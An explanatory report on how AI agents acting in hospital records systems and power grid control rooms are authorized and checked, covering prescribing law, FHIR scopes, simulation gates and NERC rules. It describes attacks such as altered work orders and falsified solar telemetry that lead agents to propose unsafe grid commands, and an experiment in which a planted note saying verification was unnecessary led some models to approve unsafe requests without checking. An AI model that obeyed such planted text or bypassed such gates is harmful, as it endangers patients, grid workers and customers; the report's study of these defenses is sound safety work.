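Scopes apply on top of the EHR's own permissions, which neither SMART nor FHIR describes. If the physician isn't allowed to see some of a patient's records, the server may leave them out and still report that the search succeeded. An agent checking for drug interactions could then miss a dangerous one because the server left out a psychiatric drug. A gate that relies on the same filtered search would miss it too.

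### Preparing an order and signing it

Nurses and clerks often prepare orders for a physician to sign, and an agent can do the same. FHIR uses the same type of record for a proposal and for an order that staff should carry out. One field distinguishes the two, and another shows whether the record is a draft or active. An agent with permission to create medication orders might fill in both fields itself and produce an active order, unless the EHR prevents it. It would be safer for the adapter to mark everything the agent creates as a draft, and for the EHR to activate a draft only after a clinician signs it.

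Under federal law, a prescription drug requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer it. States grant these licenses to physicians, dentists and, to varying degrees, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Software doesn't hold such a license, so Utah had to agree not to enforce some of its rules for the Doctronic pilot. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved or cleared it.

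### Controlled substances

For opioids, stimulants and other controlled substances, the United States already has something close to a permit. A rule of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), 21 CFR Part 1311, governs the software that physicians use to send these prescriptions electronically. Suppose an agent has prepared a prescription for 20 tablets of oxycodone. Under eCFR's *§ 1311.120 Electronic prescription application requirements*, the application must then take the physician through these steps:

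1. It shows her the date, the patient's full name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions and any refills, along with her own name, address and DEA registration number.
2. She marks the prescription as ready to sign. If anyone changes these details afterwards, she has to review it and mark it again.
3. While the details are still on the screen, the application asks her to authenticate with two factors. It also displays a statement that by doing so "you are legally signing the prescription(s)", in the wording that LegalFix's *§ 1311.140* reproduces.
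4. The application adds a digital signature and the time, archives the signed record and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.

The physician sees the exact prescription she is approving, unlike a user who receives Curity's "2X56" prompt. The software cannot send the prescription without her signature, and nobody else, not even another physician, can sign for her. She may sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are for the same patient and she has marked each one individually, so an agent that prepares fifty prescriptions for fifty patients can't get them all signed at once.

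The physician must use two of three factors: something she knows, such as a password; something she is, such as a fingerprint; and a device she has. The device must be separate from the computer she is using, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *§ 1311.115*. A separate device is a good defense against an agent that controls her browser and has learned her password. The defense is weaker if she leaves a security key plugged in and the key doesn't require a touch.

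Changing who may sign takes two people, so an agent with one administrator's login shouldn't be able to give itself that right. The application must also send each physician a monthly log of the controlled substances prescribed in her name, which could show her that an agent had misused her credentials. The audit trail requirement is more specific than HIPAA's, since each entry must include the time, the type of event, the outcome and, where applicable, the person who acted.

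According to CustomsMobile, the rule already allows an "agent" to enter a prescription's details before the physician reviews them, and she remains responsible if the prescription breaks the law. Federal drug law defines an agent as a person, so this passage doesn't clearly cover software. That gap may not matter much while a physician reviews every detail, because her review is the safeguard, regardless of who or what enters the prescription.

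The procedure has some gaps as a way to authorize AI agents. It does not check whether the drug suits the patient or whether the record has changed since the physician read it. The prescription doesn't have to include a diagnosis, and it can remain valid for months. The rule also doesn't apply to inpatient orders, which federal law does not count as prescriptions.

The biggest limitation of the DEA's two-factor procedure is that it covers only drugs that people may abuse or sell. A physician can prescribe apixaban or insulin without it, though either can kill a patient at the wrong dose. A hospital that wants similar protection against an agent's errors would have to choose the drugs by clinical risk.

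### When the software becomes a medical device

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support, software that helps clinicians decide what to do. The exclusion has four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

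An agent that suggests a higher dose of hydrocortisone, shows the laboratory results and cites the guideline might meet all four conditions. If the same agent places the order itself, it no longer just recommends a treatment to a professional, and nobody reviews the basis for the order before it takes effect. The agent would then probably fall outside the exclusion, and the FDA could regulate it as a device because its purpose is to treat disease. An agent that only schedules appointments or prepares bills is not a device, because Congress excluded administrative software separately.

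The FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally didn't qualify for the exclusion from the definition of a medical device. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for the exclusion. This makes it easier to sell an agent that proposes one order, but the policy doesn't cover an agent that carries out the order. The guidance isn't binding, so the FDA could change its approach.

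The fourth condition is particularly hard for language models to meet. A model can write a convincing explanation that may not reflect how it reached its recommendation. A physician can check the cited results and guidelines herself, which is probably what matters most, but she can't check a contrary result that the agent left out.

The exclusion is also limited to recommendations made to professionals. A system that advises patients directly or decides on their requests can avoid counting as a device only on other grounds. Utah can waive its own licensing rules for such a system, but it cannot waive federal device law.

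### The European Health Data Space

In the European Union, the European Health Data Space regulation entered into force in March 2025 and will apply in stages, with the main rules on exchanging patient summaries and electronic prescriptions due in March 2029. Health professionals will be able to access data about the patients they treat, and patients will be able to restrict that access and see who has viewed their data. EHR systems will need a standard logging component. For research and other secondary uses, an applicant needs a "data permit" from a public body. The permit specifies the purpose, the data and the duration. The applicant must analyze the data in a secure environment and can take out only results without personal data. These rules control how data is used after it is read, which a SMART scope can't do, but a permit covers a whole project instead of one action. The regulation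 leaves the question of who may prescribe to national law.

### Rules that are changing

HHS proposed an overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. The main proposals include broader requirements for multi-factor authentication and encryption, yearly compliance audits, and an end to the distinction between required and addressable measures (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*). HHS has moved its projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. The law firm DWT suspects that HHS will adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones.

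*HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from the EHR Association, a trade group of EHR vendors, objects that the proposed password rule refers to "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. A more basic question is how an agent would complete multi-factor authentication, since a program has no fingerprint or phone of its own. None of the proposals that Higgins and Hafkey list would require a hospital to authorize an agent's individual actions.

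The final privacy rule of November 2026 takes effect on January 19, 2027, and hospitals must comply with most of it by July 19. National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* explains that a provider that can send electronic records to a patient's chosen health app must do so, even if HIPAA doesn't cover the app. HHS declined to limit this requirement to apps that meet particular privacy and security standards.

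A patient's own AI agent might count as such an app, but HHS declined to give examples of technologies that qualify, according to DLA Piper's *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes To Right Of Access* (2026). Once the records reach the app, the provider is generally no longer responsible for that copy under HIPAA. If a prompt injection then causes the agent to leak them, the patient would have to rely on laws other than HIPAA. The rule also forbids unreasonable identity checks, such as requiring patients to appear in person when remote verification is practicable. Industry groups warned that this would make it harder to confirm that a patient had authorized an app.

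The new rule explicitly allows one use of AI. A provider may use "super intelligence (SI)", which here seems to mean AI in general, to sort patients' questions about its privacy notice, as long as patients can choose to speak to a knowledgeable member of staff.

Separate federal rules prohibit "information blocking", which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. In December 2025, HHS proposed to state in those rules that access includes automated means, including autonomous AI systems. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that HHS finalized the certification part of that proposal in October 2026 but postponed the information-blocking part. Hospitals therefore still have no explicit rule on whether they may turn away an agent that a patient or physician has properly authorized.

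## Can a grid simulation decide whether an agent's command is safe?

Grid engineers can calculate where power will flow after a breaker opens, whereas no formula can predict whether a higher dose of hydrocortisone will help a particular patient. A gate can therefore test a proposed command on a network twin, a computer model of the grid, and release the command only if the model stays within its limits. This goes further than checking whether the agent may send the command, but it is only as reliable as the model and the measurements behind it.

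### What grid agents do today

In control rooms, agents mostly read, summarize and simulate. The California ISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, already uses them in production. Owners of power plants and lines send it about 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a group of agents analyzes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, compares them with past outages and flags anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with the California ISO, and he reports how fast the agents work but not how many problems they miss.

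The US National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing eGridGPT, an assistant that combines a language model with a digital twin of the grid. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* shows the assistant responding to a flood of alarms by asking the operator yes-or-no questions, including whether to rerun a power-flow calculation and whether to redispatch generators. The operator approves either action with the same yes, although rerunning the calculation by mistake wastes some computing time, while redispatching generators by mistake could change what power plants produce.

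*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists reasons such tools have been slow to reach control rooms. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets, utilities avoid cloud services for critical systems, and it is unclear how the certification that human operators need would apply to AI. Meanwhile, AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* describes trials of AI tools in a national laboratory's operations center, and POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports federal funding for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks.

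Research systems also propose actions. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) use a language model to plan switching, battery use and cuts in customers' load that would clear an overload or a voltage problem. Their software runs each plan on a copy of the network and reverses the plan if the problem remains. They call the system exploratory and don't consider it ready for production. Rojas and colleagues built an agent to repair simulated networks after equipment failures. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by about half.

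### Why a permitted command can overload a line

Suppose two identical lines connect a power plant to a city. Each carries 60 megawatts and can safely carry 100. An agent proposes opening the breaker on one of them for maintenance. The breaker exists, the command has the right format, and the agent has permission to operate the breaker. But opening it would make the other line carry all 120 megawatts, 20 more than it safely can.

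At night, when each line carries only 40 megawatts, the same command would be harmless. A check of the command's format or the agent's permissions gives the same result in both cases, because the command contains no information about the second line or how much power is flowing.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes how an attacker could alter a work order so that it tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The resulting command looks normal, but it could overload other lines or cut part of the network off from the rest. An agent could also propose such a command without any attacker.

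### TwinGridShield's release rule

TwinGridShield is a gate that judges a command by its predicted effect. The agent has no credentials for the equipment, so every command has to pass through four steps:

1. The agent chooses from a closed list: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one location, or do nothing. The gate checks that the equipment exists and that the numbers are in range.
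2. The gate applies the command to a read-only copy of the grid's current state and calculates the new flow on every line.
3. The gate compares the result with fixed limits. The network must stay connected, every line and generator must stay within its rating, and the load cut must stay within one limit for all customers and another for critical ones.
4. If the result meets every limit, the gate releases the command. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits that the command would break, and escalates to an operator or a separately certified controller.

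Rafy writes the rule as a function of the grid's state *x* and the proposed action *a*:

G(x, a) = 1 if *a* is well formed and f(x, a) ∈ S, and 0 otherwise

Here *f* is the simulation, which predicts the state after the action, and *S* is the set of states that meet all the limits. The gate releases the command only if *G* equals 1.

The simulation uses DC power flow, a simplified method in which the power on a line is proportional to the difference in voltage angle between its two ends. This reduces the problem to a set of linear equations, and the gate typically took 0.18 milliseconds per decision on a small network. Because the method treats voltage as constant, the gate can't detect a command that pushes voltage out of bounds.

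Rafy proves that no released command can break the limits under two assumptions. The first is that nothing bypasses the gate, which Bhattarai and Vu's theorem also assumes. The second is that the simulation predicts the outcome exactly, which no real simulation does.

### Zero unsafe releases, and why that proves little

Rafy tested the gate on a standard test network with 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. A program proposed commands at random, without using a language model. In 500 attacked trials, Rafy set the program to pick an unsafe command with a probability of 84%, and it did so 421 times. These figures therefore don't measure how often a prompt injection would fool a real agent. The trials only supply bad commands for comparing different checks.

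| Check before release | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format of the command | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped none of the unsafe commands, because all of them were well formed. The text filter caught only attacks with wording it recognized. TwinGridShield released no unsafe command and blocked no safe one.

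However, the test's design guaranteed this zero, much like the one in Lim and colleagues' bank test, because the same simulation had determined which commands counted as unsafe. Rafy points this out and treats a different experiment as the main evidence.

In that experiment, Rafy kept the gate's model fixed and changed the simulated grid. When the load at each bus was up to 20% above or below the gate's figure, the gate accepted 5.6% of unsafe commands. When every line's real rating was 20% below the modeled one, it accepted 30.1%. With a rating error of only 5%, it accepted about 10%.

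Rating errors do more damage than load errors because they all push in the same direction. If one bus uses more power than expected and its neighbor uses less, the two errors partly cancel on the lines that serve them, but there is no such cancellation when every line can carry less than the records show. This is plausible, since a line can safely carry less on a hot, still day, and a utility's records may not reflect the current condition of its equipment.

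A utility could set the gate to use a limit for every line that is 20% below the recorded rating. In Rafy's test, that would have matched the real ratings and removed the errors. On a grid with accurate records, though, the gate would refuse some safe commands. During a disturbance, one of those might be the redispatch that relieves an overloaded line.

The experiment also tested only one command at a time on one snapshot of a small network. It didn't test whether an attacker could use a series of individually acceptable commands to leave the grid with too little spare capacity, or how the gate would perform with an outdated record of which breakers are open.

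### Four rules for a transmission control room

A gate can also enforce procedure without predicting physical effects. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, a September preprint, built an assistant for operators of a high-voltage transmission network and tested it on a model of the Greek grid. A governance layer between the language model and the network twin enforces four rules:

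- The agent can use only nine approved tools.
- It can take at most five steps per request.
- It needs an operator's approval for any action with side effects.
- Every number in the results it shows the operator must come from a calculation or a database, or from the checked parameters of the request.

To enforce the last rule, the layer gives each result a label such as F1, and the model refers to the label in its answer. The layer then fills in the value, unit and time. If the model writes a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows the calculated results instead.

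For an action with side effects, the layer creates what amounts to a permit, a single-use token that by default expires after five minutes.

Mylonas and colleagues tested the layer on 118 tasks, including 14 adversarial ones. They ran the full set five times with their main model, for 590 runs, and three times with each of four models, for 1,416 runs. All four rules held in every run. The main model completed 93.7% of tasks over its 590 runs. Under attack, it proposed 15 times to use a tool that wasn't on the list, and the layer blocked it each time.

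Without the layer, the same model executed the action in all 45 runs that required approval. This is not very surprising, because in 36 of those runs the task was an ordinary request for the action, and nothing in that version could make the model wait. More surprisingly, calculated or retrieved data supported every number in only 39% of its answers.

The gated actions were simulating a line outage and starting a forecast with either of two tools, so none of them affected the grid. The test software acted as the operator and approved whatever the model proposed, so the experiment can't show whether a person would catch a bad proposal. In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model named one line when the task had asked for two. The layer correctly created a token for the action as proposed, even though the proposal was wrong.

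The rule about numbers has a similar weakness. In three runs, the model requested a simulation of the neighboring hour, so every figure it showed was a genuine result for the wrong time. Mylonas and colleagues note that an operator could spot such a mistake because the answer displays the time, but this helps only if the operator reads the time.

The network twin is also too coarse for judging individual commands. It represents the country's transmission system with 35 buses and splits the measured total load equally among 20 points. That is good enough for testing procedures, but a gate that must predict whether one line will overload needs data on where the power is going.

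### When the agent and the gate rely on the same data

Even a detailed simulation starts from a description of the grid as it is now. Utilities directly measure only a few points on local distribution networks. Software combines those measurements with forecasts, equipment records and reports from solar plants to produce a state estimate, a best guess at the voltage across the network.

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), a November preprint, studies what happens when this estimate is wrong. The agent uses the estimate to propose a command, and the gate uses it to simulate that command. If the estimate is wrong, both can reach the same wrong conclusion, and their agreement then adds no information.

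The error can be deliberate or accidental. Solar plants often report their output through cloud services run by manufacturers, and Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the products of three major vendors. A utility's records may also accidentally show a solar plant on the wrong phase, which is one of the three separate conductors that a distribution line usually has.

Utilities already use statistical tests to find bad measurements by checking for readings that contradict each other. But most solar plants have few other sensors nearby whose readings could contradict a false report.

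Xia's proposed gate therefore looks for evidence outside the solar plants' reports. It is designed for requests from solar plants to send more power into the network when the operator has capped their output. Extra power raises the local voltage, which must stay between 95% and 105% of its nominal value (0.95 to 1.05 per unit).

The gate first runs an ordinary simulation with the usual tests for bad data. If the request passes, the gate picks the four places where the simulation predicts the largest voltage rise and asks customers' electricity meters there for new readings. The meters report through a separate channel. At each place, the gate then checks that

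y + Δv ≤ 1.05

where *y* is the meter reading and Δv is the predicted rise. If all four places pass, the gate can carry out a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compare the change in voltage with the prediction. If any check fails, it refuses the request and escalates it to an operator.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose there is a request to export more power from a group of solar plants, and someone has falsified the plants' reports so that the voltage nearby looks lower than it is.

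| | From the state estimate | From an independent meter |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage now | 1.031 | 1.036 |
| Predicted rise | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Voltage after the command | 1.047 | 1.052 |
| Within the 1.05 limit? | Yes | No |

On a 240-volt supply, the limit is 252 volts. The predicted voltage is about 251.3 volts using the estimate and about 252.5 volts using the meter-based check, so an ordinary simulation gate would approve the request and Xia's gate would refuse it.

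The estimate and the meter reading differ by only 0.005, and a typical meter error in Xia's experiments was about 0.003. A gate that just checked whether the two roughly agreed would probably have approved this request. Xia tested such a gate, and it approved 58% of unsafe requests when the telemetry was false. Recalculating the final voltage from the meter reading works much better, because even a small difference matters when it takes the result past the limit.

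By the same arithmetic, the gate sometimes refuses safe requests. If the true voltage after the command would be 1.048 and the meter reads 0.003 too high, the gate calculates 1.051 and refuses. With four meters, a high reading from any one of them can cause a wrong refusal.

### What the independent check achieved

Xia simulated a 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar plants. One program represented the real grid, and another represented what the operator believed about it. The experiment included 1,654 requests that would each bring the voltage close to the limit, some with accurate data and others with false telemetry or faulty records.

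The main comparison covers 147 unsafe requests with falsified solar telemetry. It also includes 148 safe requests with accurate data to measure how often each gate wrongly refuses a request.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved with false telemetry | Safe requests refused with accurate data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
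| Same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A safety margin works poorly here because it has to be so large that it blocks nearly everything. The independent check refuses far fewer safe requests, although refusing 22% of them would still be a nuisance. All of those requests lay within 1% of the limit. Xia expects the check to refuse almost nothing further from the limit, so a utility could reserve it for cases where the simulation predicts a result close to the limit.

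Increasing the number of meters from one to sixteen cut the gate's approvals of unsafe requests under false telemetry from 19% to 0.2%, but raised its refusals of safe requests from 11% to 37%. On-demand readings also take minutes, so the method suits a planned increase in solar output better than a disturbance that an operator has to contain in seconds.

An engineer might instead add the new meter readings to the state estimate and rerun the simulation. Xia compared this method with the direct check, with both tuned for a similar rate of false refusals. The gate approved 32% of unsafe requests when it used the updated estimate, against 8% with the direct check. The estimate weighs the few new, genuine readings against the false ones, so they corrected only about a sixth of the error. Giving all solar telemetry much less weight closed most of this gap, but the utility would have to know in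 advance which source to distrust.

Xia then tested attacks designed against the new gate. They initially got 87% of unsafe requests through, because the predicted rise still depended partly on the plants' own reports. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the limits the operator had set. The best attacks in the test then got 20% through, compared with 78% against the gate that put the same meter readings into its estimate. That is still a large share for a safety system, and attackers using methods outside Xia's fixed set might do better.

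The gate also performed poorly when phase records were wrong, approving 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary simulation gate. The meters are less independent here because the utility uses the same records to know which phase each meter is on. The trial step helps because it tests how the real grid responds, but a small trial may change the voltage too little to distinguish from measurement noise.

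### Language models that check on their own

In those experiments, Xia ran every request through every gate, so no agent was involved. In a further study, the language models Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 decided on the requests. Before deciding, they could run the simulation, read up to twelve meters and try part of a request. They were compared with a simple script that treated the state estimate as correct.

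Under false telemetry, the script approved every unsafe request. The language models did not fail in this way, though Xia had expected them to. With no gate and no instructions to verify anything, they read meters in 89–100% of episodes. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced, refused or escalated the request. Across 174 decisions on unsafe requests with false telemetry, they caused no violations.

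The models were less reliably cautious when Xia added a note to the data saying that verification wasn't necessary. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong places. Opus wasn't affected. Wrong phase records caused another five violations across the three models, and writing the checking procedure into the prompt didn't clearly help with those five.

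Xia applied the independent gate to the decisions the models had already made, and the gate removed seven of the eight violations and added none. It had little effect on useful work because the models were already stricter than the gate. They allowed only 68–76% of the extra solar output that would have been safe, while the trusting script with the gate allowed 96%.

### Does the check have to be mandatory?

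This result seems to support mandatory gates, but the gate's check was both mandatory and better than the one the models improvised. Xia separated these two differences by giving Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. When the gate accepted a request, it issued a token for those exact settings. In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the agent decided, while in the mandatory version it accepted only decisions with a matching token.

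Each row of the table shows the results for 164 unsafe requests. The last column shows how much of the requested solar output the agent released when the request was safe and the data were accurate.

| Decision-maker | Use of the checker | Episodes in which it used the checker | Violations | Safe output released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | Voluntary | 93% | 10 | 77% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Mandatory | 99.7% | 12 | 72% |
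| Sonnet 5.5 | Voluntary | 100% | 11 | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Mandatory | 100% | 14 | 79% |
| Script that never checks | Voluntary | 0% | 72 | 97% |
| Script that never checks | Mandatory | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The models used the checker in 93–100% of episodes, even though at least half of the unsafe cases came with false telemetry or faulty records that the models had no direct way to recognize. Requiring them to use the checker didn't reduce violations. The small increases in violations are within what chance would produce, so they don't show that the requirement did harm.

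This counts against the simple argument that a gate improves safety because agents can't be trusted to check. These agents did check, and nearly all the remaining violations came from requests the checker had wrongly accepted. Requiring agents to use a checker doesn't correct the checker's mistakes. Another script, which always submitted its proposals to the checker before acting, caused 11 violations, about as many as the language models.

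When checking was voluntary, the script that never checked caused 72 violations, including one for every unsafe request under false telemetry. Mandatory checking prevented all of them, but it also prevented the script from releasing any solar power, because the script never requested a token.

A utility can't be sure which kind of agent it will have next year. A new model might check less often, or an attacker might find a more persuasive note than the one Xia used. Xia tested only models from one company, with 50 cases in each condition, and the attackers didn't adapt to the agents' habits. The requirement reduced the two models' safe solar output by 2 to 5 percentage points, a difference that may also be due to chance, so it looks like a worthwhile precaution.

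To reduce the remaining violations, the utility would have to improve the check. Almost all of them involved wrong phase records, mostly after the gate had tried only a quarter of the request. After trials of that size, 44 of the 135 settings it accepted were unsafe, compared with 1 of 119 after trials of half the request. This is partly because the gate uses the smaller trial when the voltage is closer to the limit. A larger trial would reveal more errors, but would itself be more likely to push the voltage over the limit. Correcting the phase records would avoid this risk and improve both the agent's proposals and the gate's decisions.

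## Which rules govern who may command the grid?

Even an accurate simulation can show only that a command would keep the grid within its electrical limits, not that the agent has the right to send it or that nobody is working on the line. Utilities had procedures for checking both long before AI agents, and some resemble a permit.

### Select before operate

A control center usually reaches a breaker through a remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation. Many utilities communicate with these units over DNP3, a protocol from the 1990s that offers a two-step command called select-before-operate. Suppose the control center wants to open breaker 12:

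1. The control center sends a "select" message that names the output for breaker 12 and the operation, including how long the signal to the breaker should last.
2. The terminal unit checks that the output exists and supports this operation. It doesn't move the breaker. It repeats the message back with a status code and starts a timer, which utilities often set to a few seconds.
3. The control center compares the reply with what it sent, and stops if they differ.
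4. If they match, the control center sends an "operate" message with identical contents.
5. The terminal unit checks that this message matches the selection and directly follows it, and that the timer is still running. Only then does it open the breaker. If the timer has run out, it refuses and returns a timeout code.

Like a permit, the selection covers one exact action, expires quickly and works once, and the terminal unit checks it before carrying out the action. But the unit doesn't check who decided to open the breaker or why. A program that can send the first message can also send the second, so an agent with access to the SCADA system would pass every step. The procedure was meant to protect against garbled messages and equipment faults. DNP3 also has a "direct operate" command that skips the selection.

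It is also a poor defense against attackers. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, 2026), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, warns in its January roadmap for the security standards that DNP3 and similar protocols often lack encryption, integrity checks and protection against replayed messages. DNP3's authentication extension is optional.

IEC 61850, a newer family of standards for substations, has a stricter version of select-before-operate. The device can reserve the breaker for one client, refuse a command that would violate an interlock, and report afterwards whether the breaker moved. Each command also has an "originator" field that distinguishes a remote operator from a remote automatic function. An agent's commands would presumably belong in the automatic category. But the sending software fills in this field, so a utility could rely on it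 only if a trusted adapter, not the agent, wrote the value.

### Switching orders, tags and repeat-back

For planned work, an operator follows a switching order, a written list of steps that names each device and what to do with it. Before a crew repairs a line, for example, staff might open the breakers at both ends, open the disconnect switches, test that the line is dead and connect it to ground. A second person normally reviews the order before anyone carries it out.

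Staff also put tags on the open switches to show that people are working on the line. US worker-safety rules require tags at the remote control points too, and require the employer to disable remote control of those switches if their design allows it. Nobody may re-energize the line until every crew has released it and staff have removed the grounds and tags.

A gate that relied only on a network twin could miss this danger. If the twin doesn't include the crew's grounds, closing the breaker looks harmless because it adds a line and relieves the others, but it could kill someone. The gate therefore needs to read the tags as well. The agent must also have no way to bypass the SCADA system, because a tag that exists only in the SCADA database doesn't stop a command sent straight to the terminal unit.

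Operators give many instructions by phone. Under NERC's standard COM-002, the person who receives a spoken instruction has to repeat it, though not necessarily word for word, and the person who gave it has to confirm the repetition or give the instruction again. This catches a misheard breaker number, but not an error in the original instruction. If an agent drafts an order with the wrong breaker number, both people can follow the procedure correctly and still confirm that number.

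NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, and the definition excludes discussion of options. An agent's suggestion therefore isn't an operating instruction until an operator issues it. The rule that instructions must be repeated back covers conversations between two people, so it might not apply if an agent phoned a power plant with a synthetic voice.

### Who may decide in real time

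NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, standard PER-003, requires certified operators in the real-time positions that control the high-voltage grid. It applies to reliability coordinators, which oversee a wide area; balancing authorities, which match generation to demand; and transmission operators, which run the lines. Each organization must be able to show an auditor who was on duty and that person's certificate. The required competencies include emergency operations, protection and voltage control.

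Uncertified staff may do these tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. The team that drafted an earlier version of the rule explained that it didn't want any trainee left in control of the grid (NERC, 2010).

The standard is about people and doesn't mention software that chooses its own actions. An agent can't hold a certificate, so it can't fill one of these positions. A cautious utility could treat it like a trainee, with a certified operator at the desk watching it, but that works only while the agent acts slowly enough for the operator to follow.

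In practice, this leaves an agent three roles. It can advise, as the California ISO's agents do when they flag anomalies in outage requests. It can prepare a switching order or a command for an operator to review and send. Or it can act within limits that engineers set in advance, as conventional software already does.

The best-known example of such software is automatic generation control, which adjusts power plants every few seconds without a human decision on each change. It calculates the area control error, which, leaving out small corrections, is

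ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S)

NI_A and NI_S are the area's actual and scheduled net exports in megawatts, F_A and F_S are the actual and scheduled frequency in hertz, and B is a negative constant that describes how strongly the area should respond to frequency. Suppose an area exports 980 megawatts instead of 1,000, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and B is −50 megawatts per tenth of a hertz. The error is −20 − 10 = −30 megawatts, so the program raises output by about 30 megawatts, dividing the increase among the plants that follow its signals and keeping each plant within its limits.

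An operator can supervise this program without approving each signal because the program follows a fixed formula and the operator can suspend it. An agent that picks a different kind of action each time doesn't follow a fixed formula. A gate could partly make up for this by restricting the agent to, say, small changes in the output of named plants, but a formula might then do the job better.

PER-003 also leaves out much of the industry, including local distribution utilities and companies that only run power plants. A separate NERC training standard, PER-005, covers some people in local transmission control centers who can act independently. A company could let an agent manage a fleet of solar plants without any certified operator of its own, although the grid operator could still order those plants to change their output.

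### The security standards and an agent

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They sort the computer systems behind the high-voltage grid into high, medium and low impact. A device counts as a critical part of such a system if its failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. An agent that can send breaker commands would almost certainly run on such a device, but one that drafts next week's maintenance schedule probably wouldn't.

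The table covers the standards that matter most for an agent. They apply mainly to high- and medium-impact systems, and some requirements cover only systems with outside connections.

| Standard | What the utility must do | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004, access authorization | Train people and check their backgrounds, grant access by need, and end remote access within 24 hours of a dismissal | An agent has no background to check, and it may keep working for someone who has left |
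| CIP-005, remote access | Restrict traffic at the network boundary and add protections for remote sessions by people | The agent may not count as a person |
| CIP-007, system security | Close unneeded ports, install patches, control accounts and log logins | A login record doesn't show what the agent was asked to do |
| CIP-010, change control | Record the installed software and approve changes to it | The model can change while the installed software stays the same |
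| CIP-013, supplier risk | Assess vendors before buying, and plan for their security incidents and remote access | The standard doesn't specifically address changes in a model's behavior |
| CIP-015, network monitoring | Look for unusual traffic inside the protected network | A harmful command can look like an ordinary one |

Change control is a particular problem. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a vendor's model update can change how a tool behaves without altering the baseline that CIP-010 requires, so the utility's change process may never detect it. A utility could close this gap by recording the model version and the agent's standing instructions in the baseline and having the gate refuse proposals from any other version.

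NERC warns that network monitoring tools produce many ambiguous alerts if a utility doesn't know what traffic to expect. An agent's traffic is easier to predict if the agent is limited to a closed list of actions than if it can call any tool at any time. CIP-015 is still phasing in, and NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) agenda listed a new version for adoption in June.

FERC describes the CIP standards as results-based, meaning they don't prescribe a technology. A utility may therefore use a permit gate to help it comply, but the standards don't require it to authorize each command separately.

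### Is an agent a remote user or a program?

NERC's glossary defines interactive remote access as access that a person initiates from outside the protected network. The definition excludes system-to-system communication, such as a program that copies measurements to another computer every ten seconds. An AI agent's access could be classified as either interactive remote access or system-to-system communication.

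If an operator at home tells an agent to open breaker 12 and the agent logs in, a person has arguably initiated the access. CIP-005 then requires the session to use encryption and multi-factor authentication, and to pass through an intermediate system, a controlled computer between the outside world and the protected network. The operator can supply a fingerprint or a code, but this shows only that she was present when the session began. If the agent keeps the session open and sends forty commands over the next eight hours, she does not have to authenticate again for any of them.

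If an alarm triggers the agent and it connects on its own, the access appears to be system-to-system communication. The rules then no longer require the intermediate system or multi-factor authentication. The utility must still limit traffic at the boundary to what it needs and be able to see and cut off a vendor's active sessions, including those between programs.

Under the second reading, oddly, the agent that acts with the least human involvement faces the fewest access checks. That made sense when system-to-system communication meant software that did the same thing every time. Some cases also fall in between. If an operator tells an agent in the morning to keep the voltage in range all day, the agent's first command at noon results from the operator's instruction, though no human chose that specific command.

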